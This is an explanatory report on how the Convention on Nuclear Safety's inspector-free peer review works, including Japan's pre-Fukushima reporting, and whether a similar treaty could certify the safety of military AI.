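# The Convention on Nuclear Safety as a model for certifying the safety of military AI

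## What is the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and why compare it with military AI?

The Convention on Nuclear Safety is a treaty on the safety of civil nuclear power plants. Governments adopted it in Vienna in June 1994, and it came into force on 24 October 1996. Its secretariat is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna. In *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, the IAEA counted 98 contracting parties in December 2025: 97 states and one regional organisation, the European Atomic Energy Community.

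Roughly every three years, each contracting party submits a national report on how it meets each obligation in the treaty. The other parties read the report and send written questions, and a smaller set of parties, called a Country Group, discusses it at a review meeting. This peer review does not include plant visits. A poor report brings no penalty, because the drafters wanted an "incentive" convention, which relies on common interest and encouragement rather than punishment. The treaty also does not limit the number or kind of reactors a state builds.

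The Convention on Nuclear Safety looks like a weak treaty because it has no inspectors and sets no limits. But if rival armed forces will not accept either, they might sign a treaty like it on artificial intelligence, which is the reason for the comparison. The comparison is awkward because the convention covers only land-based civil nuclear power plants. It excludes the reactors that armed forces run, which are the closest nuclear equivalent to a military AI system.

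### From Three Mile Island to Vienna

A power reactor splits uranium atoms to make heat, which produces steam that drives a turbine. The fuel stays hot after the operators stop the chain reaction because the fragments of the split atoms keep decaying, so a reactor needs cooling even when it is off. If the cooling fails for long enough, or the chain reaction runs out of control, the fuel can melt or burst, and radioactive gas and dust can escape from the building and spread on the wind.

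The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 released very little radioactive material, but the one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 released a great deal. Washington's *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* (1997) recounts that fallout from Chernobyl spread over Eastern and Western Europe, even though the plant was about 250 miles from the nearest international border of the time.

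The accidents also damaged nuclear power politically in other countries. Washington lists the effects: American utilities cancelled or deferred more than a hundred planned plants, the Netherlands dropped two, and the governments of Austria, Denmark and Ireland renounced nuclear power. The accidents were not the only cause, since the last American order in her account dates from 1978, before either of them. Still, a utility that had done nothing wrong could lose future business because of a mistake on another continent. States therefore had a shared accident interest, meaning that they all had reason to prevent an accident in any one of them, even if they were too far apart for fallout to matter.

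The first legal response dealt with what to do after an accident. In September 1986 governments approved one convention on early notification and another on emergency assistance, and 51 countries signed within hours. IAEA experts had recommended similar procedures a few years earlier, but states had not been ready to make them binding.

A treaty on preventing accidents took longer. In September 1991 the IAEA held a conference in Vienna on the future of nuclear safety, on the initiative of European governments. The participants concluded that each state should remain the main enforcer of safety at its own plants, and that an "integrated international approach" deserved consideration. *International convention on nuclear safety*, a 1994 account by the IAEA officials Jankowitsch and Flakus, describes the negotiations that followed. An open-ended group of legal and technical experts, chaired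 by Z. Domaratzki of Canada, met seven times between May 1992 and February 1994. Ninety experts from 45 countries attended the first meeting, and 123 from 53 countries attended the third. The group agreed in October 1992 that the treaty would have an incentive character, and in May 1993 that it would cover only civil power plants and leave radioactive waste to a later instrument.

Delegations from 83 states then met in Vienna from 14 to 17 June 1994 and adopted the Convention without a vote. Walter Hohlefelder, the German official who presided, pointed out that in almost half a century of peaceful nuclear energy, no binding instrument on nuclear safety had come close to existing.

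### Blix's contrast between safety and safeguards

The Convention came decades after international nuclear inspectors began work in the 1960s. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, explained why when he opened the conference, as recorded in the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994). He said the public needed assurance both that nuclear power was safe and that it served exclusively peaceful ends. Safety had stayed a national responsibility, while peaceful use had been "an intensely international concern" since before the IAEA existed. Each state could choose whether to renounce nuclear weapons, but once it had done so by treaty, strong international measures existed to verify that it complied.

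This contrast involves two kinds of duty. One is a restraint obligation, a duty not to build, deploy or exceed a stated kind or number of systems. For example, the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons forbids members without nuclear weapons to acquire them. The IAEA carries out inspections, called safeguards, to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors visit facilities, compare the state's records with the material on site, check the agency's own instruments and surveillance equipment, and confirm the stocks of fresh and spent fuel.

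The Convention on Nuclear Safety consists of safety obligations, which are duties to run a system so that accidents are unlikely and their harm is limited. Each party must have a regulator that is separate from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy (Article 8). It must also ensure that safety is assessed before a plant is built and throughout its life (Article 14), and that there are routinely tested emergency plans (Article 16). Safety and safeguards obligations can apply to the same building with little overlap. For example, a safeguards inspector may count the fuel assemblies in a reactor hall but have no role in checking whether the emergency pumps work.

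Article 6 comes closest to a restraint obligation. If a state cannot bring an old plant up to standard, it should plan to shut the plant down as soon as practically possible, though it may consider its energy needs and the social and economic effects when it sets the date. This is still not a restraint obligation, because a state that closes an unsafe reactor may build new ones that are safe.

States had protected the national side of this division for decades. A 1960 document allowed the IAEA, in certain circumstances, to send safety inspectors to projects it assisted. According to Washington, no uninvited safety inspection took place, and in 1976 the agency replaced the word "inspections" with "safety missions". Review missions developed instead, in which foreign experts visit a plant or regulator at the host's invitation. By 1994 one such programme had advised the operators of 56 plants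 in 27 countries. These missions are not part of the convention. At the 1994 conference Iraq proposed a right to inspect power plants for compliance with the new treaty, but the adopted text contains no such right.

Some of the reluctance was about sovereignty and commercial secrets, but Washington also records better reasons. Reactor designs differ so much that the same rule may not suit two plants. A standard that every government could accept might be weaker than those the stricter governments already enforced. And a country short of electricity may judge the risk of an old reactor differently from a rich one, as the Soviet Union did.

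Blix told the delegates that the practical difference between the treaty and the agency's existing recommendations was "perhaps not very great". States did, however, feel more committed to something they had signed as law.

### Military AI and a certificate for safety alone

Military AI is AI software that armed forces build into sensors, data systems, command systems and weapons. Researchers at Brookings, a think tank in Washington, say that its uses include surveillance, data analysis and the delivery of conventional, cyber and nuclear weapons, and that both the American and Chinese armed forces are actively developing it. Some of it is already in use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) surveys AI-powered weapon systems that their owners have announced or deployed.

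This report uses two invented examples. The first is a targeting aid that analyses drone video and intercepted signals and gives an officer a ranked list of suspected missile launchers. The officer decides what to strike. Its developers trained it on desert imagery, and over snow-covered farmland it starts to mark tractors as launchers. An officer with forty entries to review before dawn approves strikes on several of them. The second is an autonomous drone that flies to a set area, then identifies and attacks armoured vehicles without human approval. It loses its satellite signal, drifts over a border and hits a convoy of a state that was not in the war, so the failure harms another country, as fallout from a nuclear accident can. That state's government now has casualties and perhaps a few hours to decide whether it believes the attack was an accident.

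Safety-only certification is an attestation by a national body, the national certifier, that military AI meets safety practices. It does not limit what the AI can do or how much of it is fielded. For the drone, the certifier might attest that engineers had tested it with its navigation jammed, that it lands when it cannot determine its position, and that units log and report malfunctions. The certifier would not assess the drone's range or warhead, or the number stockpiled, so the same certificate could cover ten drones or a hundred thousand.

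The national certifier would do the job that Article 8 gives to the nuclear regulator. Its independence would be a concern too, because the office that buys the drones should not be the one that certifies them. The Belfer Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, already recommends testing and certification standards for responsible military AI. The new element would be a treaty under which states report on their certification and answer each other's questions.

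A government that rejects limits and foreign inspectors might still accept safety-only certification, mostly because it would give up so little. The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests how much that matters. Under that plan, the United States proposed in 1946 that an international authority take charge of all phases of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. One study covered in Hatz's survey, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that no scheme that locks in one country's lead will look fair to its rivals. Safety-only certification avoids this problem because it leaves countries that are behind free to catch up.

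Secrecy is another reason to leave certification to each country. A foreign inspector who checks how a targeting aid fails would also learn how to make it fail, and no army will give a rival that knowledge. A national certifier already has access to such secrets. Armies also have selfish reasons to want most of what a certificate would attest, because a drone that attacks the wrong convoy may next attack its own side.

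If armies would test their weapons anyway, a treaty that asks them to do so may be easy to sign and change nothing. And without an inspector, outsiders can't be sure whether an attestation reflects a careful review or is only a formality.

So far, states have accepted only similarly undemanding terms on military AI. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, lists a Chinese position paper, a US-led political declaration, a UN General Assembly resolution and the documents of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), 60 countries signed a statement at the Seoul summit in September 2024 that affirmed human control where AI is used in nuclear command. The signatories included the United States, Britain and France, but not China or Russia, the other two permanent members of the Security Council.

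### The debate over nuclear models for AI

Hatz found 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI governance from the nuclear domain, and sorted them into four problem areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The works on international institutions mostly draw on the IAEA, particularly its monitoring and verification, while the works on safety draw on national regulators such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Her discussion doesn't mention the convention, perhaps because an international treaty about safety falls between these two groups.

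The idea of an "IAEA for AI" gained prominence in mid-2023, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and the UN Secretary-General, but soon drew objections. In a Chatham House comment, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued that nuclear control works because weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and leave traces that reveal secret work, even in tiny amounts. They argued that safeguards would fail for AI because it is general-purpose software with no equivalent bottleneck or trace. They added that there was then no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) replies to this last point that the key states now agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security. It also notes that the IAEA's first safeguards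 covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

The Chatham House objection is a good one when applied to safeguards, but most of it does not apply to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The Convention's parties ask each other how known plants are run, rather than counting nuclear material or searching for hidden plants. Part of the objection still applies, though. A state that conceals a large release of radioactivity risks exposure, because neighbours can measure the traces. But when a targeting aid picks the wrong house, the rubble looks much the same whether the cause was bad software, bad intelligence or intent.

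Hatz argues that nuclear comparisons can be useful even without a close likeness. They supply concepts, widen the range of policies people will discuss, and show what is unlikely to work. One study in her survey, on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, is directly relevant to military AI. The more complex the safety technology, the more trust the two sides needed, because each exposed sensitive information to help the other.

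A few works come closer to the convention without using it as a model. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, study safety bodies in aviation and nuclear power, but these are associations of companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) borrows the idea of safety culture from the nuclear industry and site visits from the IAEA. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) cites the convention in a footnote, but its main text credits the IAEA's nuclear safety work with "rigorous inspections" and refers the reader to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This confuses safety with safeguards, the two things Blix contrasted. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty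 devoted entirely to restraint.

No published proposal appears to use the Convention on Nuclear Safety as a model for military AI. The comparison is an analysis, with no official text or sponsor behind it. Its value depends on the nuclear record, especially on two questions. Did a shared interest in preventing accidents keep national reports honest when no one could check them on site? And if governments would accept even this mild treaty only with their military reactors excluded, what does that imply for a convention that would cover only military systems?

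## How does the peer review work without inspectors?

Without plant visits, governments reviewing a state have to rely on its own account of its plants, its answers to their questions, and what their experts already know. The latest round ended in Vienna on 24 April 2026, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) gives enough dates and figures to trace how it proceeded.

The parties began that round on 5 September 2024 with an organizational meeting, where they formed seven Country Groups. National reports were due on 1 September 2025, written questions by 15 December, and written answers by 16 March 2026. The review meeting opened on 13 April. Article 21 allows at most three years between review meetings, and the parties kept to that limit from 1999 until the pandemic. They did not meet in 2020, and held the eighth and ninth meetings together in March 2023, six years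 after the seventh.

### The national report

Article 5 of the convention requires each party to report before every review meeting on "the measures it has taken to implement each of the obligations". According to the IAEA's booklet *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024), the nuclear regulator should write the report and involve the companies that hold the operating licences. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did this for the 2026 meeting, producing *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's safety body.

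Each report has to make sense without reference to earlier ones. A state that has no nuclear plants and plans none can submit a short report, mainly on its laws, regulator and emergency plans. Other states must cover their whole national safety programme. The parties call this a self-assessment, and each state has considerable freedom in how it does it. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Rules of Procedure and Financial Rules* (2025) gives each party the right to choose "the form, length and structure it believes necessary", within guidelines on content.

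Suppose a state reports that its engineers have recalculated the worst flood that could hit a riverside power plant, and that the plant can withstand it. A reader abroad learns that somebody did a calculation, but not how high the water would come or whether the emergency diesel generators, which power the cooling pumps when the grid fails, stand above that level.

### Written questions and answers

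Article 20 gives every party a reasonable opportunity to discuss the other parties' reports and to seek clarification. Any party may question any other, including those outside its own Country Group. Parties post their questions on a secure IAEA-run website, where all parties can read both the questions and the answers.

In the invented case, a regulator downstream might ask for the flood level and the height of the generators. The state might answer that the water could reach four metres and that it moved the generators to a platform at six metres some years ago. This is a useful exchange. An engineer who knows the river, or who runs the same type of reactor, could notice that four metres is too low, or that the state has mentioned the generators but not their fuel tanks. What the engineer can't do is go and look at the platform. The procedure works well against vague, incomplete or implausible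 claims, and has little to offer against a false claim that sounds right. (Whether states did in fact mislead each other is a separate question.)

The reviewed state also has some influence over the questioning. Questions are due four months before the meeting, and a late one is accepted only if both the reviewed state and the chair of the Country Group agree. A coordinator sorts the questions by treaty article and looks for common themes, then sends this analysis to the reviewed state for clarification before anyone else sees it. The coordinator, chair, vice-chair and rapporteur all come from countries outside the group.

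### The Country Group session

Before the first review meeting, in 1999, the parties decided to form groups of countries, each of which would read its members' reports from beginning to end. They had also considered forming groups by subject, so that one group would read every country's chapter on emergency planning and another every chapter on siting. They chose groups of countries because a plant's safety depends on how its parts work together. A weak regulator matters more if the operator is also short of money, and a group that read only about regulators would miss this.

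The parties review each other in groups chosen by lottery. The IAEA's *《核安全公约》审议过程细则* (2025), the Chinese edition of the guidelines on the review process (INFCIRC/571/Rev.9), sets out the current method. The secretariat sorts the parties by the size of their nuclear programmes. Those with large programmes are then drawn at random and assigned to the groups in turn, followed by those with small programmes and those with none. If three of the seven largest programmes land in one group, the draw starts again. Neighbours and allies therefore can't arrange to review each other, and the groups change from one meeting to the next.

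At the session, the state under review gives a short presentation on what has changed since the last meeting, what it did about the problems noted then, and what difficulties it has now. Its regulator should lead the delegation, and people from the power companies may attend. After the presentation, the state goes through the written questions and the group discusses the report. Group members take part fully. A party from another group may join in if it sent substantive written questions or comments on that report by the deadline. Otherwise, it may only listen.

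The groups have little time for each country. In April 2026 the seven groups met on five days and 79 parties gave presentations, so each group covered a little over two countries a day. The parties had chosen to shorten the sessions beforehand, and the Summary Report describes the timetable as already congested.

### Does the reviewed state agree its own report?

Each session produces a Country Review Report, which summarises the group's conclusions on one national report. The rapporteur drafts it from the written questions and comments and posts the draft two weeks before the meeting. The group then edits the draft during the session and adopts it by consensus.

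On a plain reading of the rules, the state under review is part of that consensus. Under the IAEA's rules of procedure, each group reviews "the Contracting Parties within that Group", so the reviewed state is a member, and matters of substance require consensus. The IAEA's 2025 guidelines have all members of the group discuss and agree the Country Review Report as full participants. No provision calls for the reviewed state to recuse itself. Its power to block a finding about itself is not explicit in the guidelines, but it follows from these rules taken together.

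A state that objected to fair criticism would have to do so in front of about a dozen foreign regulators, who could refuse to consent to a flattering text. The rapporteur also reports points of disagreement at the closing session. But a group with half a day for each country has good reason to soften a sentence and move on. In 2026 the groups reached consensus on every Country Review Report. Nobody records the sessions, so outsiders can't check how often groups soften criticism to reach agreement.

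The IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023) suggested that a Country Review Report comment on the national report's general quality and transparency. The list of recommended contents in the 2025 version omits both and covers only basic facts about the nuclear programme, progress on earlier findings, planned improvements and overall conclusions. Reviewers can still complain about a thin report in the comments they post on the secure website, but the guidelines no longer prompt the group to include the complaint in the text that everyone agrees. This looks like a step backwards for a process that depends on the state's own account. The 2025 version is more open in another respect, since the rapporteur must now give all parties ample opportunity to comment on the drafts.

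### Four labels in place of a grade

A Country Group attaches four labels to what it finds, and the 2023 and 2025 guidelines define them in the same way.

- A **challenge** is a difficult issue for the country. It may be a demanding task beyond day-to-day work, or a weakness that the country needs to put right.
- A **suggestion** is an area for improvement, and specifically an action the country needs to take to implement the Convention better.
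- An **area of good performance** is a practice, policy or programme that the country has carried out well and that deserves praise, even if others do the same.
- A **good practice** is a new or revised measure that contributes significantly to safety. At least one country must have proved that it works, few others may have adopted it, and it must be of use to countries with similar programmes.

If the state with the riverside plant hasn't finished its flood study, the group might record that as a challenge. If it has no procedure for updating such studies when the climate data change, the group might suggest that it adopt one. Moving the generators uphill would probably count as good performance. It would be a good practice only if the state had found a new way to do it that others could copy.

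A state can face a challenge without being at fault. For example, a regulator may have to replace a generation of retiring engineers even if it has managed its staff perfectly. The reviewed state often proposes its own challenges. A suggestion is more pointed because, by definition, it concerns how the state carries out its treaty obligations. It is the closest a Country Group comes to finding that a state falls short.

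Groups make suggestions sparingly. In 2026 they recorded 164 challenges, 57 suggestions, 207 areas of good performance and 22 good practices, so at least 22 of the 79 countries that gave presentations received no suggestions. These numbers are a poor basis for comparing countries, though. The parties had introduced checklists to help groups identify areas of good performance and good practices more consistently, but in 2026 they noticed that groups still used different methods and reached different results.

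A challenge or suggestion leads to another round of questions. The state should explain in its next national report what it has done, and a different Country Group will discuss the answer about three years later. A state that did nothing would have to admit that to these new readers or avoid the question.

### The public summary

At the closing session, the rapporteurs go through the main observations on each country in turn. The country may reply, and other parties may comment. The session is private, and only the parties can read the Country Review Reports.

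Article 25 requires one public document, a summary report that the parties adopt by consensus. Journalists may attend the opening of the meeting and the adoption of the report. Under the guidelines, the summary lists the parties that submitted and presented reports, but describes concerns and good practices without naming countries. The public can therefore identify a state that neglects its reporting more easily than one that neglects the safety of its plants. Readers of the 2026 summary, for example, can learn that Peru's report was late, but not which parties have trouble finding reliable suppliers and keeping qualified staff.

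The public learns somewhat more from the national reports. The secretariat posts each one within 90 days after the meeting unless the state objects. Before then, each state decides whether to publish its own. By the April 2026 meeting, 12 parties, including Canada, France, Belarus and Switzerland, had published their reports on the IAEA website, and some others had used national websites.

### Who took part in 2026

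The Convention on Nuclear Safety's Summary Report is unusually frank about participation.

| April 2026 review meeting | Number |
|---|---|
| Contracting parties | 98 |
| Parties that attended | 87 |
| Parties that attended but gave no presentation | 8 |
| Parties that sent no national report | 13 |
| Parties that sent a report late | 11 |
| Parties that asked no written questions | 33 |
| Written questions | 5,481 |
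| Questions answered on time | 5,246 |
| Questions answered late | 156 |
| Questions never answered | 79 |

Parties answered nearly 99% of the questions, and about 96% on time, even though the treaty has no penalties. That is a good record, but the figures don't show how many of the answers were evasive. The asking was less evenly spread, since 33 parties asked no questions and the other 65 asked an average of about 84 each.

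Most of the failures to take part came from states with no reactors. Of the 98 parties, 37 have nuclear power plants that are running, under construction or permanently shut down. Going by the lists of names, all 37 submitted a report, attended and gave a presentation. Nine parties, none of which has a nuclear power plant, sent no report, asked no questions and did not attend: Benin, Bolivia, Cambodia, Congo, Lebanon, Liberia, Madagascar, Mali and Myanmar. Their absence makes the treaty look less universal, but it didn't keep any reactor from being reviewed.

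A few gaps among the nuclear states are more troubling. China, which has one of the world's largest reactor fleets, sent its report late, leaving other parties less time to study it. Mexico, which operates reactors, asked the other parties no questions. Bangladesh did not respond to the written questions it received, even though it is building its first plant and foreign advice is most useful at that stage. Iran has a power reactor at Bushehr but is not a party to the convention, so the review doesn't cover it.

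Earlier meetings suggest that participation has grown with membership, while the share of parties taking part has stayed about the same. Around 2010 the treaty was in force for 64 parties, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety*, a report by the US Congress's audit office. The trade outlet Daily Energy Insider reported 79 countries for the 2017 meeting, a less reliable figure than an official count. In 2023, 81 of 91 parties took part, which the yearbook article *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)* calls the highest participation to that date. In 2026, 87 parties took part, the same 89% share as in 2023.

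Incomplete participation is a long-standing problem. In 2014 the parties reminded each other of their duty to attend, and the presidents of the 2017 and 2023 meetings both remarked on the problem. Liberia, one of seven countries that joined between the 2023 and 2026 meetings, sent no report and did not attend. It is easy for a government to join, and some governments evidently treat the treaty's duties as optional afterwards.

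### Secrecy and disagreements

Article 27 protects secrets in three ways. A party keeps any right its own law gives it to withhold information, including personal data, commercial secrets, and anything that concerns national security or the physical protection of plants. If a party shares protected information, the others must keep it confidential and use it only for the purpose for which they received it. The debates on national reports are also confidential, whatever their content.

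The IAEA's booklet justifies closed debates on the usual ground that people speak more openly in private. This is plausible, since a regulator may admit to foreign colleagues that its inspectors are overstretched but hesitate if the remark could appear in a newspaper at home. The right to withhold information is harder to defend as a way to encourage openness. Each state applies its own law, and the Convention sets up nobody to decide whether a claim of secrecy is reasonable. The damage is limited in civil nuclear power, because most of what reviewers need to know about pumps, training and emergency plans is not secret, but in a treaty on military systems the national security exception could cover nearly everything worth reporting.

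If two parties disagree about what the Convention means or how it applies, Article 29 requires them to consult within the framework of a meeting of the parties to try to settle the matter. The article provides no arbitrator or court, and no next step if consultation fails. When parties disagreed in 2026 about the reporting on the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, the president's report only recorded their statements.

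A majority of the parties can call an extraordinary meeting under Article 23, as they did after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. The same consensus rule applies at that meeting, so the majority can force a discussion but cannot adopt a finding that other parties oppose.

A state therefore comes out of a review with some labels, some conclusions and a list of things to report on next time, but no pass or fail. No party or IAEA official certifies that its reactors are safe, and the Convention provides no fine, suspension or expulsion for a state that ignores its obligations. The IAEA's booklet nevertheless lists public assurance that national arrangements "conform to international standards" among the treaty's benefits. The review can give some indirect comfort, since dozens of foreign regulators have had the chance to object, but it doesn't end in a finding that a state conforms. Formal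 permission to run a reactor comes from the national regulator, which can suspend or revoke the licence it grants under Article 7.

### Why there are no inspectors

The IAEA's *The Agency's Health and Safety Measures* (1960) once allowed it to send safety inspectors, but the rules covered only some nuclear work. An article in the IAEA's *Bulletin* explained that the agency's safety standards applied to work it assisted or was directly associated with, and to states' other activities only "at their request". A government that built reactors without the agency's help could ignore the standards.

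Washington records that the agency had never inspected a plant without an invitation. The agency had also dropped the word "inspections" from its rules in 1976. The Convention's negotiators therefore had no working inspectorate to include in the treaty and would have had to create one.

They would also have had to decide what inspectors should check. The preamble commits the parties to fundamental safety principles rather than "detailed safety standards", and the articles are similarly general. States must take "appropriate steps", give their regulator "adequate" resources and make "reasonably practicable" improvements. An inspector at the riverside plant could measure the flood wall, but the Convention doesn't say how high it should be. The national regulator decides that. Either foreign inspectors would have to enforce each country's own rules, which its regulator already does, or governments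 would first have to agree on detailed common rules, which they had declined to do.

A safeguards inspector has an easier task than a safety inspector would, because he can check whether the quantity of nuclear material a state has declared is there. Safety is a judgement about how people and machines will behave when something goes wrong, and competent engineers can disagree about it after seeing the same plant. This is a fair reason not to expect a simple verdict from inspectors, but a weaker reason to keep them out, since they could at least check whether the generators are where the state says they are.

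The IAEA, as secretariat, doesn't take the place of inspectors. Article 28 has it convene and service the meetings and pass on information, but gives it no authority to grade national reports. The parties may ask it for a general paper on important safety issues, based on everything the agency knows. The guidelines call for that paper to give observations on common problems, so it is not a check on whether a particular state has told the truth.

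### Missions to plants and regulators

*The Role of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Integrated Regulatory Review Service* (Nicic, 2016) lists the IAEA's review missions separately from legal instruments such as the Convention.

An Operational Safety Review Team, or OSART, visits a power plant. Most of its members are experienced people from plants and regulators in other countries. They watch staff at work, interview them, read procedures and compare what they find with the IAEA's safety standards. At the riverside plant, they could walk to the generators, watch a test and ask the night shift what it would do if the river rose.

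An Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission visits the regulator to examine whether it has the legal powers, independence, staff and methods it needs. Its members would focus less on the generators than on whether the regulator had checked the operator's flood calculation and could have ordered a shutdown if the calculation was wrong.

Both kinds of mission give a far better view than a desk review. But the host decides whether to request a mission and, for an OSART, which plant it visits. The host also knows the date well in advance and has time to tidy up. A government with something to hide can decline to invite anyone without breaking any rule of the Convention.

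The national report links the two systems. For the 2026 round, parties were to describe what they had done about the findings of international missions and of earlier review meetings. A Country Group can therefore ask about problems that foreign experts saw on site, which is the closest it gets to direct evidence. It can also ask a state why it has had no missions, but the state only has to reply in writing.

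## Were the national reports honest?

The peer review can only be as good as the reports that states submit, so it matters whether those reports are honest. Honesty can mean that a report contains no false statements, that it leaves out nothing important, or that the state is open about its own weaknesses.

In the riverside plant example, the state makes a false statement if it writes that its emergency generators stand at six metres when they stand at two. Suppose instead that the generators do stand at six metres, and the state reports a flood level of four metres but leaves out a newer study by its engineers that puts the water at seven. Every sentence is true, but the reader is badly misled. This is a material omission, because the state has held back something that would change a competent reader's mind. A state could also describe both studies in full and still lack candour, if it presented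 its flood protection as perfectly adequate and left the reviewers to work out that it is the weakest part of the plant.

An outsider can prove a statement false with one independent record that contradicts it, such as the findings of a review mission or a whistleblower's letter. An omission is harder to prove, because the outsider has to show what the report's authors knew when they wrote it. That usually requires internal papers, which tend to come out only after an accident or a scandal. Anyone can look for candour in the report itself by comparing what a state volunteers with what foreign experts had already told it.

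The closed sessions make the reports' honesty harder to judge. A delegation may have admitted there what its government left out of the document, and nobody outside would know. Researchers have to work from what states choose to publish. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that 30 parties put their national reports on the IAEA's public website for the 2005 meeting, but fewer than half of the 60 that owed a report did so for the 2008 meeting. Only five posted their answers to written questions that year. These counts exclude anything a state published only at home. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, told GAO that it had always put its answers on its own site.

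A published report shows what the Country Group found in the closed sessions of the previous meeting, because the report responds to those findings.

### GAO's audits of 1997 and 2010

GAO first examined the treaty in January 1997, three months after it came into force, and pointed out that it relied on self-assessment and peer pressure. Governments had not yet settled how much detail the reports should contain or how other countries would critically review them. GAO could describe the risk that countries would report dishonestly, but it had no national reports to check. In 1999, the year of the first review meeting, American regulators told GAO that they expected the reports to be uneven, because some countries had smaller programmes and fewer resources than others.

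By 2010 the parties had held four review meetings. GAO sent a web survey to 64 parties, and 32 completed it. The survey ran from October to December 2009, according to GAO's separate volume of results (GAO 2010). The auditors also interviewed representatives of 17 parties, eight of which had not completed the survey, so they heard from 40 parties in all. They promised respondents anonymity to encourage frank answers.

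| Subject of the question | Answers from the 32 parties |
|---|---|
| Usefulness of the Convention in strengthening nuclear safety | Nearly all called it very or somewhat useful |
| Whether peer review encourages detailed and accurate reports | Most thought it very or somewhat likely |
| Quality of national reports over the previous ten years | Three-quarters saw an improvement |
| Letting the public observe review meetings | About two-thirds were against |
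| Lack of performance metrics | Half thought it limited the Convention's usefulness |
| Lack of resources for writing the national report | Almost half reported this problem |
| Lack of resources for sending people to every Country Group | More than three-quarters reported this problem |

The respondents were a fair sample, since GAO found that they and the parties that did not answer had a similar spread of regions, reactor numbers and length of membership. But they were judging their own work. GAO asked the people who write and review national reports whether the process makes the reports accurate, and did not check any report against a plant. The survey is good evidence that regulators found the process worth their time, but much weaker evidence that their reports were true.

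Some of the interviewees thought that confidentiality had made their own national reports more comprehensive. They may be right, but other experts had told GAO that publicity about a state's progress can make it comply. A state that wants to hide something from its voters will prefer confidentiality, but so will a regulator who wants to speak freely, and outsiders can't tell the two apart.

The complaint about metrics also bears on honesty, because a country can mislead more easily with a word like "adequate" than with a number. GAO recommended that the State Department encourage parties to use metrics in their reports. As an example, it cited the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body that publishes indicators in 11 areas, including accidents at work and unplanned automatic shutdowns. Such indicators might have exposed a badly run plant, but probably not the problem that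 destroyed Fukushima Daiichi. Its sea wall was too low, and a plant can run for years behind such a wall without an unplanned shutdown.

### Japan's report of September 2010

Japan is the best test of the reports because an accident there made the files public. The Government of Japan published its *National Report of Japan for the Fifth Review Meeting* in September 2010, ahead of the meeting due in April 2011. The country then had 54 working power reactors. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi plant on the Pacific coast, and three reactors melted down.

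Japan's regulator at the time, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), wrote the report with help from other parts of the government and from the Federation of Electric Power Companies, the utilities' association.

Much of the report is candid. In July 2007 an earthquake struck Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another TEPCO plant, and the Government of Japan published the shaking measured under each of the plant's seven reactors beside the shaking the designers had assumed. Under Unit 1 the measured acceleration was about two and a half times the assumed maximum. TEPCO found 3,600 deviations from the equipment's required state, 85 of them important for safety. Slightly radioactive water ran into the sea. Staff could not get into the emergency response room because the doorway had bent. The government also listed the six recommendations and seven proposals that an IAEA team made after 17 days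 at Kansai Electric's Mihama plant.

A government that only wanted to look good would have left most of this out. But very little of it was secret, so there was not much risk in reporting it. The 2007 earthquake had been world news, and Kansai Electric had published the IAEA team's findings a year before.

The report also lists seven challenges that other countries had given Japan at the 2008 meeting, with Japan's response to each. Two concerned earthquake safety. The others concerned following up an IAEA mission to the regulator, inspections, periodic safety reviews, the use of risk analysis, and workers' radiation doses. None of them, as Japan listed them, mentioned tsunamis.

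The challenge on periodic reviews came closest to the weakness that mattered. The Country Group wanted Japan to improve these reviews, taking into account possible "back-fitting", which means making an old plant meet a newer standard. The Government of Japan replied that its periodic reviews did not cover a plant's design. It said it had not made back-fitting a general requirement because the plants had been designed with more than the necessary safety margin. It added that when a new insight about design came up, the margin was assessed to see whether it was still sufficient.

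Japan's answer was truthful and alarming. The reviewers had asked the right question, and Japan had told them that its system did not routinely make old plants meet new standards, giving the safety margin as its reason. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa seemed to support this reasoning, since the running reactors had shut down safely despite shaking far beyond the design assumption. But a margin that may let a strong building survive an earthquake twice as bad as its designers expected does not protect a plant from flooding. A wave slightly higher than the ground the plant stands on can reach all its electrical equipment at once.

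### Tsunamis and the loss of all power

Article 17 of the Convention requires states to evaluate everything about a site that could affect safety, and to re-evaluate it as necessary. In its chapter on this article, the Government of Japan listed weather, soil, water conditions and earthquakes among the things a licence applicant must study. Designers had to allow for "the severest conditions of anticipated natural phenomena". The chapter mentions that all the plants stand on the coast, where they can draw sea water for cooling, but it does not contain the word "tsunami" or give a wave height for any plant. The government mentioned the coast to reassure neighbouring countries that the plants were far from them.

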